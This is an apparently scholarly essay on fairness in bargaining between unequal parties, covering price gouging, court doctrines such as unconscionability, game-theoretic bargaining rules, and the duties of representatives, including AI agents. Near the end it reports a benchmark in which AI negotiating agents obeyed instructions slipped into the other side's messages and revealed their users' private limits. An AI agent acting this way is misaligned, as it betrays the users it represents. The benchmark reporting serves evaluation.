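As with the tug, many people condemn price gouging, the sale of essential goods at very high prices after a disaster. Zwolinski (2008) argues in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* that this condemnation is largely mistaken. He rejects the common beliefs that laws against price gouging are justified, that the practice is immoral even where it is legal, and that it reflects badly on the character of those who engage in it.

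Suppose a storm cuts off a town's electricity. A man two hundred miles away can buy ten generators for $500 each and deliver them for $2,000 in fuel, van hire and lost wages. He has to charge $700 each to break even. At $900 he makes $2,000, and ten households get power. If a law capped the price at $600, he would lose $1,000 on the trip, so he would stay at home and the households would go without power. Nobody blames the thousands of other people who stayed at home, although they did less for the town than he would have done by selling at $900.

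With a cap of $800, however, the man would still make $1,000, so he would still come, and each buyer would save $100. Wertheimer recognised that a ban on exorbitant prices can help in this way when the seller has a monopoly and would rather trade at a lower price than not at all. In a competitive market, where prices are already close to costs, the same ban would only drive sellers away. Legislators writing a general rule before a disaster won't know which situation they will face.

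Zwolinski objects to some emergency prices. In later work he wrote that demanding a stranded person's entire net worth for a rescue from the desert would be wrongfully exploitative, even if the person was stranded through poor planning. His defence of price gouging is strongest when high prices bring in supplies that would not otherwise arrive. It is weaker for a tug that is already in the harbour and would make money at £200. Even then, a low fee might lead the owner to station the tug elsewhere next winter.

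The philosopher Allen Wood warned that preventing an exploitative deal may leave the vulnerable person worse off than the deal would have. He suggested removing the vulnerability as one alternative. In the example above, the harbour authority could pay the £900 a year to keep a tug ready, on condition that it tows any ship in danger for £20.

### Gains from skill and gains from need

The tug's master needed no special skill to get £1,000. In other deals, the weaker party has no urgent need, and the stronger party gains because it is cleverer or knows more.

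A chess player who exploits a weakness in her opponent's defence does nothing wrong, because both players chose to compete under rules that allow this, and the loser gives up only what he agreed to risk. People selling their possessions have not usually agreed to such a contest.

Suppose an art dealer sees a painting for sale at £100 in someone's garage, recognises it as a work worth £50,000, and buys it. The owner, who would have taken £50, is pleased with the sale. In the dealer's favour, expertise takes years to acquire, and without it the painting might have stayed in the garage or gone to the dump. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that people buy and sell information, for example when students pay for a university education, so an advantage in information is not always unfair. If dealers had to share everything they knew before buying, they would have less reason to search.

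But the owner would have refused £100 had she known what the painting was, so the sale passes the test of actual acceptance but not informed acceptance. If she asks what the painting is worth and the dealer says "about £100", he deceives her. If he says nothing, the case is harder. Encouraging dealers to search is a reason to let him make a profit, but it isn't obviously a reason to let him keep nearly all of the £50,000, since he might search just as hard for half of it.

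Suppose the machine seller can tell from a buyer's questions that early delivery is worth 130 to the buyer, and charges 129. Unlike the painting's owner, the buyer knows what it is buying and would accept 129 even if it knew how the seller had set the price. But the seller's skill creates less value than the dealer's. If the sale would have taken place at 100 anyway, that skill only transfers 29 from the buyer to the seller, as some forms of price discrimination do.

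This skill would be worth very little if several equally good suppliers were competing, because the seller would have to charge close to its own cost of 70 even if it knew the buyer's limit exactly. The seller can charge a high price because the buyer lacks alternatives, and it uses its skill to judge how high to go. By Wertheimer's test, 129 is therefore unfair if a competitive market would have produced a much lower price, but by Valdman's, the seller does no wrong as long as the buyer can reasonably do without the machine.

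The same skill is much more troubling when the other side is in need. A tug master who could judge exactly what the ship's owners stood to lose might have asked for £9,900 instead of £1,000. Superior skill can greatly increase what a party extracts from someone who can't refuse or doesn't understand the deal, though skill alone does not make a gain unfair.

### How courts treat harsh bargains

Courts deciding which of these deals to enforce start from a strong presumption in favour of what the parties agreed. In *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974), in the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, Lord Denning gave the example of a homeless man who agrees to a high rent just to get a roof over his head, and said that the judge-made common law would not interfere.

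Duress is an exception based on illegitimate pressure. If a pawnbroker refuses to return an item unless its owner pays more than is due, an owner who urgently needs it can pay and then recover the excess. The pawnbroker is threatening to withhold the owner's own property, which he was already entitled to get back for the smaller sum, whereas the ship Port Caledonia had no such claim to the tug's rope.

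Maritime courts have a separate rule for salvage, or rescue at sea. They enforce an agreed fee unless it is "manifestly unfair and unjust", in which case they set a fair one. The Port Caledonia's owners benefited from this rule. But in *Connolly v. The Steamship Dracona*, a Canadian court held that a salvage agreement is valid unless the ship's side shows both that the price was exorbitant and that the rescuer extorted the promise under unfair circumstances.

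Herbert Bundy was an elderly farmer whose only asset, Yew Tree Farm, was worth about £10,000. His son Michael's plant-hire company owed money to Lloyds Bank, where both men had been customers for years. Bundy had already pledged the farm as security for £7,500, after his solicitor advised him on the limit of what he could afford. In December 1969, when the company was in worse trouble, the bank's new assistant manager came to the farmhouse with forms filled in for £11,000. Bundy signed them on the spot, without independent advice. The company collapsed five months later, and the bank sued to evict him.

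All three appeal judges set the guarantee aside. Two relied on undue influence, a doctrine that covers the abuse of a relationship of trust. Bundy relied on the bank for advice, so the bank had a duty to make sure he got advice from someone independent. Denning agreed but proposed a much broader principle, "inequality of bargaining power", that would unite duress, undue influence, salvage and other grounds for relief. A court would give relief when someone without independent advice accepted very unfair terms because need, ignorance or infirmity had gravely weakened their bargaining power. Undue influence or pressure must also have played a part, but the stronger party need not have meant any harm.

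Unlike the tow, Bundy's guarantee hardly benefited both sides. The bank did not promise to keep lending, and it required the company to set aside a tenth of its income. In Denning's view, Bundy put up his home as security and got nothing for it, and the company gained only a short respite.

English judges have since rejected Denning's principle. In 1985, the House of Lords held that restricting freedom of contract for this purpose was essentially Parliament's task (Paterson and Bant 2024, *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy*). Parliament has taken on much of it, with consumer laws that can strike out unfair terms without proof that a business took advantage of anyone. Judges have also developed a rule for people like Bundy. A bank that takes a guarantee from a borrower's relative must take steps to reduce the risk of undue influence, usually by making sure the relative gets legal advice.

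Unconscionability is the doctrine closest to the philosophers' idea of exploitation. It lets a court set aside a bargain that one party obtained through the other's weakness. Paterson and Bant describe four versions of the doctrine.

| Country | Weakness the claimant must show | Are bad terms required? | Must the stronger party be at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Serious disadvantage, such as poverty, ignorance or lack of advice | Yes, oppressive ones | Yes, it must have exploited the weakness in a morally culpable way |
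| Australia | Special disadvantage in judging one's own interests | No, but they are evidence of advantage-taking | Yes, it must have dealt unconscionably when the disadvantage was known or evident |
| Singapore | An infirmity | No, but the stronger party must show the deal was fair | Yes, it must have exploited the infirmity |
| Canada | Weakness or vulnerability that creates unequal bargaining power | Yes, improvident ones | No |

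The Canadian version comes from the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in a case against Uber. David Heller delivered food for UberEats in Toronto and earned about $500 a week. As the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020) explains, he had clicked to accept a long standard contract that he could not negotiate. The contract sent all disputes to mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands, where starting a case would cost US$14,500, more than he earned in half a year. Heller wanted to bring a class action in Ontario claiming that drivers were employees, and Uber asked the courts to stop it.

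In *Uber v. Heller*, the majority applied a two-part test that requires an inequality of bargaining power and an improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly disadvantages the weaker. Heller's contract met both parts, so the arbitration clause was invalid. According to York University's *No “Rule of Uber”* (2020), the ruling allowed the drivers' proposed $400 million action to go on to the next stage. It did not decide whether Heller was an employee. *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, called the result predictable because of the cost of arbitration.

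The majority's reasoning was more contentious. Courts in Ontario and Alberta had previously required a grossly unfair deal, a lack of suitable advice, an overwhelming imbalance caused by something like illiteracy or illness, and a stronger party that knowingly took advantage. As the law blog points out, the Port Caledonia's master would probably have failed that test, since he was competent and understood exactly what he was agreeing to. The new test covers people who have little choice as well as people who don't understand the terms. If someone is so desperate that any deal would be an improvement, a court asks whether the stronger party gained an undue advantage. Under Canadian law, a deal can therefore be unacceptable even if it is better than nothing for the weaker party.

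Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but only because it denied Heller any real access to justice. He warned that the majority's test gave so little guidance that it risked "ad hoc judicial moralism". Justice Côté would have upheld the clause on condition that Uber advanced the filing fees.

Changing the terms afterwards avoids part of the problem with banning harsh deals. The ship was already safe when a court cut the tug's fee, and Heller could keep delivering food without the arbitration clause. But people who expect courts to rewrite their contracts will bargain differently. Employers in Canada used to protect severance agreements by telling departing employees to get legal advice and giving them time to do so. Under the new test, a deal can still be improvident if the advice did not help the employee protect their interests. According to the blog, this makes a settlement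 less valuable to the employer, who may then offer less for it.

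## Rules for dividing the gains fairly between unequals

A court that rejects a bargain as unfair has to choose other terms. The court that cut the tug's fee settled on £200, but another might have chosen £150 or £400. Game theorists have devised rules that pick one division of the gains for any bargaining problem. Some philosophers have built theories of justice on these rules, while others argue that a bargain can't show what is fair when one side entered it with an advantage. They disagree mainly about how far the inequality between the parties should affect their shares.

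A simple case shows how the rules differ. A and B can share 100 if they agree on a division, and otherwise get nothing. A's utility equals the money A gets. B's utility is the square root of the money B gets, so 25 is worth 5 to B and 100 is worth 10. This makes B more averse to risk than A. B would accept as little as 25 for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing, whereas A would want at least 50.

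### Nash's solution

Nash listed four conditions for a reasonable solution:

- Pareto optimality: the agreement is on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or unit of either party's utility scale does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

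He proved that only one rule meets all four. It selects the agreement that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

This is the earlier formula for differences in skill, but with equal weights. As before, *u* is a party's payoff from the agreement and *d* is its no-deal payoff.

For the proof, we take the agreement with the largest product and rescale both parties' utilities so that no deal gives each of them 0 and this agreement gives each of them 1. No available agreement can then give them a combined total above 2, because mixing in a small chance of such an agreement would raise the product above 1. If every division of a total of 2 were available, the parties' positions would be interchangeable, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would require 1 each. Only some of these agreements are actually available, but 1 each is among them, so by the independence condition it is still the solution.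 Scale invariance lets us undo the rescaling.

If A gets *x* of the 100, the product is *x*√(100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 66.7. Nash's solution therefore gives A 66.7 and B 33.3. Symmetry doesn't require equal shares of the money, because A and B value money differently.

B's aversion to risk costs B a sixth of the money. Suppose the two are about to agree on 50 each, and either could hold out for 1 more at some risk that the talks collapse. The extra 1 would raise A's utility by 2%, so A would accept a risk of up to about 2% to get it. It would raise B's utility by only 1%, so B would accept a risk of only up to about 1%. A can therefore push harder. With 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B, an extra 1 would raise either party's utility by 1.5%, so both would accept about the same risk.

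Poorer people often have more to fear from leaving with nothing, so Nash's solution tends to give them less. That is plausible as a prediction about self-interested bargainers but harder to accept as a standard of fairness. The formula also treats a poor person who needs the money the same as a rich one who dislikes risk. But Alvin Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed in 1982 that a risk-averse party may do better when the agreement itself is risky.

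### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed replacing the independence condition. They thought all possible agreements should affect the result, including those nobody expects to choose. Under their replacement, monotonicity, B should not end up with less if, for every payoff A might get, the most B could get at the same time stays the same or rises.

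Nash's solution can violate this condition. Suppose two partners can choose between projects that bring them utility gains of 100 and 0, 75 and 75, or 0 and 100, or use a lottery among these projects. Nash's solution gives each of them 75. If a new project then becomes available that would bring the first partner 100 and the second 70, Nash's solution selects it, and the second partner's gain falls from 75 to 70 even though the partners' opportunities have improved.

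The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule compares each party's gain with the most that party could gain while leaving the other no worse off than with no deal. It selects the agreement on the Pareto frontier that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum. In the partners' case each gets about 77, through a lottery with a 77% chance of the new project and a 23% chance of the one that brings the second partner 100. In the division of 100, A's maximum utility is 100 and B's is 10, so the rule requires

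*x*/100 = √(100 − *x*)/10

and *x* is 61.8. B gets 38.2, which is more than under Nash's solution but still less than half.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is monotonic, but its result can change when prices that the parties would not have chosen are ruled out. In the machine sale with early delivery, the seller's cost is 70, the buyer's value is 130, and both rules set the price at 100. Suppose the buyer can't pay more than 100. Nash's solution is still 100, because the limit excludes only higher prices. But the seller's largest possible gain falls from 60 to 30, while the buyer's remains 60, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now sets the price at 90, which gives the buyer twice the seller's gain.

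A lower price may seem fair if the buyer is poor, but it seems less fair if the buyer is a rich company that gave its agent a small budget. The rule treats both cases alike, so it rewards a party that can restrict what the other might get.

### Equal gains and the comparison of utilities

Kalai's proportional rule, published in 1977, satisfies both monotonicity and the independence condition. It keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio and makes them as large as possible. If the ratio is one to one, the parties gain equal utility, and economists call the rule egalitarian.

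The rule is not scale-invariant, so someone has to decide how A's units of utility compare with B's. If one unit means the same for both, equal gains require *x* = √(100 − *x*), and A gets only 9.5. If one of B's units is worth ten of A's, so that the whole 100 would benefit each equally, A gets 61.8. The rule divides the money equally only if one of B's units is worth about 7.1 of A's.

| Rule | A's money | B's money |
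|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| Equal money | 50 | 50 |
| Equal utility gains, if one of B's units is worth one of A's | 9.5 | 90.5 |
| Equal utility gains, if one of B's units is worth ten of A's | 61.8 | 38.2 |

An egalitarian rule of this kind does not necessarily favour the needy. If B is poor and even a little money makes a great difference to B, then B needs less money than A to gain the same amount, so equalising the gains can leave B with the smaller sum. A rule that tried to equalise how well off the parties are after the deal would usually favour B, but it would have to take account of what they owned beforehand.

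None of these rules has every property that seems desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) notes another problem with Nash's solution when there are more than two claimants, which is that if someone joins or leaves, some of the remaining claimants can gain while the rest lose. The entry concludes that no solution is clearly best, and that choosing one commits a theorist to particular moral judgments.

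All three rules also measure gains from what each side would get without a deal. If the machine seller threatens a shutdown, as before, and money measures utility equally for both, each rule gives the seller 68 and leaves the buyer 8 worse off than if they had never met. A different rule would help this buyer only if it also measured gains from a different starting point.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

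The philosopher Richard Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, tried to settle a dispute between neighbours by calculation. Luke, who plays classical piano, and Matthew, who plays jazz trumpet, live in adjoining flats, can hear each other, and have to decide who plays when. The payoffs below are whole-number equivalents of Braithwaite's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives on a scale from 0 to 1.

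| On a given evening | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both play | 1 | 2 |
| Only Luke plays | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew plays | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |

Luke and Matthew would each most like to play alone, and each would rather listen to the other than have both play at once. They differ in their worst outcome, which is both playing for Luke and silence for Matthew. Matthew therefore has what game theorists call a threat advantage, because he minds both playing at once less than Luke does.

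Braithwaite wanted to divide the evenings so that both men gained equally from cooperating, which required a common unit of utility. Each man has a cautious strategy that guarantees him a minimum average utility whatever the other does. Luke gets at least 3.25 by playing on a random quarter of evenings, and Matthew gets at least 2.8 by playing on a random fifth. Each also has a strategy that minimizes the other's best possible average.

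Braithwaite assumed that Luke and Matthew would each benefit by the same amount from switching from his cautious strategy to the one that restrains his neighbour, if the other stayed cautious. Measured in his own units, the switch raises Luke's average by 2.21 and Matthew's by 2.76. On this assumption, one of Luke's units is worth 1.25 of Matthew's.

The starting point is that both men play, because that is the result if each tries to do as well as possible relative to the other in these common units. From there, they gain equally if Luke plays on 17 evenings out of 43 and Matthew on the other 26. Luke's average rises from 1 to 5.19 and Matthew's from 2 to 7.23, a gain of 4.19 for each when measured in Luke's units.

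Suppes (1958), reviewing Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired the attempt but doubted the common unit. Braithwaite had defended the unit mainly with geometrical arguments about symmetry, which Suppes thought unlikely to persuade two quarrelling musicians. Suppes wanted a justification from simpler principles about behaviour. He also defended the use of mathematics against a philosopher who had laughed at "such absurd computations", pointing out that the same method would have looked less absurd if applied to a dispute between a union and a company.

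The choice of starting point is as open to question as the choice of unit. The neighbours would not naturally end up both playing, because if either insisted on playing, the other would do better to stop than to continue the fight. If the starting point were silence instead, Luke would get more evenings under all three rules.

| Rule | Luke's share of evenings, starting from both playing | Luke's share, starting from silence |
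|---|---|---|
| Nash | 7% | 31% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 36% | 44% |
| Equal gains in Braithwaite's units | 40% | 60% |

With Braithwaite's units, using silence as the starting point exactly reverses the division, giving Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17. But silence is hardly a neutral starting point, since it is the outcome Matthew likes least.

The philosopher John Rawls rejected dividing gains according to bargaining power. In a 1958 essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, he wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness". Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls lists political power, wealth and natural endowments alongside threat advantage. Rawls held there that a fair agreement between free and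 equal people must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

A defender of Braithwaite could reply that Matthew's tolerance of noise is an ordinary matter of taste, and that an arbitrator has to take people's tastes as they are. That is a good reason to consider how much each man enjoys playing and listening, but a weaker reason to consider how well each would endure a fight that a fair arbitrator would not allow.

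### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that bargaining could still provide a foundation for morality if the parties started from the right position. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that self-interested people would have reason to accept and keep moral rules, even if they had no concern for others.

Gauthier imagined that each party begins by claiming the most it could get from cooperation without driving the others away. Since the claims are incompatible, the parties have to make concessions. A party's relative concession is the part of its possible gain that it gives up:

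(largest possible payoff − actual payoff) / (largest possible payoff − starting payoff)

Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession minimizes the largest relative concession. When A and B divide 100, A claims all of it and accepts 61.8, while B claims a utility of 10 and accepts 6.18. Each concedes 38.2% of the original claim. For two parties, the principle always gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

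Gauthier adopted Nash's solution in 1993, but by 2013 he had returned to something closer to his original view. Some theorists think such uncertainty is unavoidable because rationality alone does not determine how people should divide a gain.

Gauthier's restriction on starting points does more to protect a weaker party. He called it the Lockean proviso, after John Locke. It forbids people to make others worse off than they would have been without the interaction, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. A slave owner therefore can't treat a slave's freedom as a concession, and the machine seller can't start from the losses that its shutdown would cause. Without the threat, the seller's gain falls from 68 to 30.

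The proviso does not correct other inequalities. If one person could earn 40 without cooperating and another could earn 10, they start the bargain from those amounts. Gauthier did not think natural talents made a starting point unfair, so he let the more productive person keep the advantage.

The proviso is harder to apply to the neighbours. Without a neighbour, each could play every evening, and Luke would get about 7 and Matthew about 10. No agreement gives both of them that much, because living next door makes at least one of them worse off. They need a rule about who may make noise before they can tell who is worsening whose position.

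A stronger party may also ask why it should accept the proviso. Gauthier answered that people will not willingly keep a bargain that preserves the gains of coercion, since they have no reason to honour it once the coercion stops. This argument is persuasive if the stronger party has given up its threats or if enforcing the terms takes substantial resources, but much less so if the machine seller can restore the threat at any time by pressing a button.

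Keeping agreements raises a similar problem. Gauthier argued that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, someone who cooperates with other cooperative people even when cheating would bring a larger gain. This disposition is beneficial only if others can recognise it. Critics doubt that people can do so reliably, and a party that is much better at deception could gain an undeserved reputation for cooperating.

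The most serious objection is that every rule for dividing the surplus gives nothing to those who have nothing to offer. If working with someone adds nothing to what the others could get without them, there is no surplus to share with them. Gauthier acknowledged that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual benefit. Others may still help them out of affection, but the bargain gives them no claim to that help. Many readers take this as proof that the theory describes prudent cooperation and leaves out much of justice.

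### Mutual advantage and impartiality

The political theorist Brian Barry saw behind these disputes a general division between two theories of justice, which he contrasted in *Theories of Justice* (1989) after beginning with Braithwaite's neighbours. Under justice as mutual advantage, rules are just if they would make everyone better off than having no agreement. Under justice as impartiality, rules are just if people could accept them when unable to use bargaining power to get better terms.

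David Hume's defence of property belongs to the tradition of mutual advantage. According to Weale's *Brian Michael Barry* (2010), Hume thought that letting people keep what they securely possessed benefited everyone. Brian Barry objected that theories of this kind carry starting inequalities into the agreement. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 127* attributes to him the view that free agreement is not enough to make an arrangement just, and that its principles must be ones nobody would have reason to reject from a position of moral equality.

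Barry thought the problem was worst between generations. People living now can use up a resource or leave a dangerous waste dump. People born in two hundred years cannot threaten them or offer them anything in exchange for restraint, so no formula for dividing the gains helps.

Rawls removed bargaining advantages by limiting what the parties know. In his original position, people choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. Clever negotiators can't demand rules that favour them, because they don't know they are clever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyone behind the veil reasons in the same way, so the choice reduces to that of a single person and there is nothing to bargain over.

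Rawls thought that people in this position would adopt the difference principle, which allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. If the total is fixed at 100, each party gets 50. But suppose A has the skill to increase the total to 140, and would do so only for a share of at least 85. A's skill would then justify a division of 85 and 55, but only because B gets more than 50.

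A veil of ignorance does not by itself lead to equality. Harsanyi used a similar device but supposed that each person had an equal chance of being anyone. He concluded that such a person would choose the highest average utility. If one of B's units is worth ten of A's, the average is highest when A gets 75 and B gets 25, since giving B any more would lower A's utility by more than it raised B's. B does worse here than under Nash's solution, even though nobody has made threats or bargained. Impartial reasoning keeps B's weak position from counting against B, but it may still favour the person who gets more out of the money.

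The philosopher Thomas Scanlon proposed a test without the veil, in which people who know who they are look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An act is wrong if every such set of principles would forbid it. A person may object to a principle because of its effect on them, and others have to weigh that objection against their own. Luke could reasonably reject a principle that let Matthew gain evenings by making both of them miserable. The machine buyer could likewise reject one that let sellers shut down customers' equipment to raise prices.

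Barry adopted this test and suggested that people could use it to reject arrangements that left them in absolute deprivation, or in relative deprivation beyond some threshold. They could also reject a ban on taxing people to pay for public goods. Practices such as slavery and apartheid clearly fail the test. For less obvious cases, Barry proposed looking at decisions in real societies where all groups have political representation and people can debate public questions openly, because those decisions come closer to what equals would accept.

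However, the test does not produce a single division. Luke and Matthew might each reasonably reject getting only one evening in fourteen, but that leaves many possible divisions, including equal turns and Braithwaite's 17 to 26. Critics also suspect that we must already know what is fair before we can judge which objections are reasonable. Scanlon's approach is most useful for ruling out certain reasons for getting more, such as a willingness to do harm.

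Another objection applies to any imagined agreement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a contract nobody made can't bind anyone. Most contract theorists now reply that the imagined agreement is meant to show what reasons people have, not to bind them. Someone might similarly ask what they would advise if they had no stake in a dispute.

This reply won't persuade a stronger party that doesn't care about those reasons. Theories of mutual advantage are meant to give such a party a selfish reason to be fair, so they let its strength count heavily in its favor. The weaker party is due more under theories of impartiality, but it will get it only if the stronger party wants to justify its conduct or someone else can make it comply.

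### Fairness as a balance of power

The economist Ken Binmore argued in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) that fairness norms come from bargaining. In his view, they evolved to balance people's power and cannot replace it. People who meet repeatedly could live by many different rules, and they need a way to settle on one without fighting.

His argument starts from the folk theorem in game theory. If people are patient, expect to keep meeting, and can observe what others do, they can sustain almost any pattern of cooperation by punishing those who depart from it, provided it gives each person at least as much as they could get while everyone else tried to punish them. Suppose a seller and buyer share a surplus of 60 every month, and neither can get anything elsewhere. Either a 30–30 or a 50–10 division could last. But if the seller could guarantee itself 40 by other means, no division that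 gave it less would last, even if it seemed fair.

Binmore thought that evolution had equipped people with something like Rawls's original position for choosing among the possible patterns. Vampire bats that find blood insure themselves by sharing it with hungry roostmates, who return the favour later. Early humans who shared food were in effect agreeing on terms before they knew who would be lucky that day. Binmore suggested that people came to imagine being someone else and to reason about it as they had about their own unlucky future.

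Binmore argued that when no outside authority enforces the terms, this reasoning leads to a rule that each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to their "social index", a number that custom assigns them in that setting. If Adam's index is 2 and Eve's is 1, people will consider it fair for Adam to gain 40 out of 60 and Eve 20. Binmore expected need, ability, effort and social status to influence the division in the same direction everywhere, although the exact amounts vary between cultures. He cited psychological studies that support proportional sharing.

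Robert Sugden, an economist who shares Binmore's interest in how norms evolve, doubted that people make such calculations. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, whoever arrives first goes first because everyone has learned to expect it, not because the drivers imagine a bargain behind a veil of ignorance. Sugden thought that such rules spread because they are easy to learn and apply, and that people then come to see breaking them as unfair. Binmore agreed that norms develop gradually but maintained that Rawls and Harsanyi had identified something real about fairness norms in particular.

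Models by the philosopher Brian Skyrms offer a simpler explanation for equal division. In one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, pairs meet at random and each person claims a third, a half or two thirds of a good. Both get what they claim if the claims add up to no more than the whole, and nothing otherwise. More successful strategies become more common over time. From most starting mixtures, everyone ends up claiming half, because people who claim two thirds too often meet others who claim at least half. But everyone in this model has the same opportunities, so it explains equal sharing among equals better than it explains how a strong party would treat a weak one.

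A fairness norm can be stable and still be unjust, even if Binmore is right about where such norms come from. He accepted that the comparisons people make between one another reflect their society's power structure, and he denied having any moral authority to condemn them. He thought that calling for the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle defended it, would have achieved little. In his view, reformers should first ask which arrangements could last, and then try to move society towards one they prefer.

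That advice is useful to a reformer, but it doesn't show that a slave owner is doing wrong. Someone can accept Binmore's limits on what is feasible and still use an impartial standard to choose among the feasible arrangements.

### What each view allows to count

The table compares the views on five advantages or circumstances that can affect a bargain. "Skill" includes skill at bargaining and at producing something of value.

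| View | Skill | Patience | Alternatives | Threats | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's symmetric solution | No | No | Yes, if they change the no-deal payoffs | Yes, if they change the no-deal payoffs | Can lower a share, through aversion to risk |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | No | Yes, if they change the no-deal payoffs | Yes, if they change the no-deal payoffs | Can lower a share, through aversion to risk |
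| Proportional rule | No | No | Yes, if they change the no-deal payoffs | Yes, if they change the no-deal payoffs | Depends on how gains are compared |
| Gauthier | Productive skill only | No | Yes, unless gained by worsening others' position | No | Can lower a share, through aversion to risk |
| Rawls | Only where rewarding it helps the worst-off | No | No | No | Yes, through the position of the worst-off |
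| Scanlon and Barry | Only under principles nobody could reasonably reject | As for skill | As for skill | Not threats to do wrongful harm | Yes, as grounds for an objection |
| Binmore | Yes | Yes, by affecting which norms can last | Yes | Yes, by affecting which norms can last | Yes, as custom weighs it |

Suppose one seller of a machine raises the surplus from 40 to 60 by thinking of early delivery, while another adds nothing to the surplus but gets 15 more for the same machine by guessing the buyer's limit. Under Gauthier's theory, the first seller can earn a reward for the extra value, but the second seller's talent is left out because the theory assumes that everyone bargains equally well. Rawls would ask whether a society that lets people profit from either talent does more for its poorest members than one that doesn't.

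Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, such as its property and tax laws, and did not ask people to apply the difference principle to every purchase. Within just institutions, people may pursue their own interests as long as they follow the rules. A society could satisfy his principles and still let a skilled seller charge 115 for early delivery, while taxing the seller's income to help people who have less.

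## What a stronger representative owes its principal and the other side

A seller negotiating for itself can charge 115 for early delivery, or settle for 100 because that seems fairer. Its representative has less freedom, because the 15 it would give up belongs to the seller. A representative owes loyalty to the side it represents, but it is hard to say how far that loyalty should go when the representative is much more capable than the other side's negotiator.

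### What loyalty requires

The law treats many representatives as fiduciaries, who must put their principal's interests ahead of their own within the task they have taken on. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes extending this status to companies that train AI agents and those that offer them to users, especially where the stakes are high. These companies would have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a commission from a retailer that a shopping agent recommends. A conflict may also arise when both agents in a negotiation run on the same company's model, as in Anthropic's markets. A law firm usually cannot act for both buyer and seller without their informed consent.

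A loyal representative also has to be competent, and AI agents vary widely. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that bargained for users in 1,435 scenarios, some of which pressured the agent to reveal private information. Individual models represented their users faithfully in 6% to 75% of scenarios, while a careful rule-based program did so in 92%. When the other side slipped an instruction into its message, the models obeyed it 5% to 57% of the time. When the other side asked for a private fact or limit on some pretext, they revealed it 2% to 56% of the time.

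### Full partisanship and its critics

On the traditional view, a lawyer should pursue the client's aims by every lawful means and is not morally responsible for the harm this does to others. The usual defence is that each side has a lawyer looking for the evidence and arguments in its favour, and that a judge who hears both is more likely to reach the right result.

Bargaining solely for one's principal can be defended in a similar way, with competition playing the role that the judge plays in court. If the seller's representative asks for 125, the buyer's representative can look for another seller who charges 90. The courts can deal with fraud and unconscionable terms. A representative who held back for the other side's sake might misjudge what that side needed, and its own principal would have less reason to trust it with secrets.

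The legal philosopher David Luban criticised this defence in his 1980s essay "The Adversary System Excuse". A lawyer who harms someone justifies the harm by a professional duty, the duty by the lawyer's role, and the role by the adversary system. Luban argued that the excuse can be no stronger than the case for the system, which he thought was weak outside criminal trials. Nobody has shown that two partisans find the truth better than an impartial investigator would. In his view, the best argument for the system is that it works about as well as the alternatives and would be disruptive to replace. That argument may justify keeping the system, but it is too weak to excuse a serious wrong to someone else.

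Luban made an exception for criminal defence, where partisanship protects an individual from the much greater power of the state. This reasoning supports partisanship on behalf of the weaker party. A very able representative bargaining against an unaided buyer is more like a prosecutor, who has a duty to seek justice as well as convictions.

In 1978, the legal scholar Murray Schwartz pointed out that a negotiation has no impartial judge to correct the results of partisanship. He proposed that lawyers outside court should refuse to help a client gain an unconscionable advantage. An early draft of the American Bar Association's current rules would have required lawyers to be fair in negotiations, but the final version has no such general duty.

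Some of the case for partisanship still holds when the other side has no comparable representative. A seller must still be able to tell its representative its lowest price in confidence, and if several suppliers are competing for the order, even an unaided buyer will pay a price close to cost. But the case also relies on each side being able to check the other, which an unaided buyer with few alternatives can't do, and courts help only those who notice a problem and can afford to sue. These gaps are a reason to restrict the methods a stronger representative may use. They are a weaker reason to make it seek an equal split, because it would then have to work for both sides.

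### What lawyers may say

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules that, as ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* explains, are the basis for most states' rules for lawyers. Rule 4.1 covers truthfulness towards people other than the client. Hope Todd, in an ethics column for the District of Columbia Bar, quotes the local version, which prohibits a lawyer from knowingly:

- making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person;
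- failing to disclose a material fact when disclosure is necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule prohibits disclosure.

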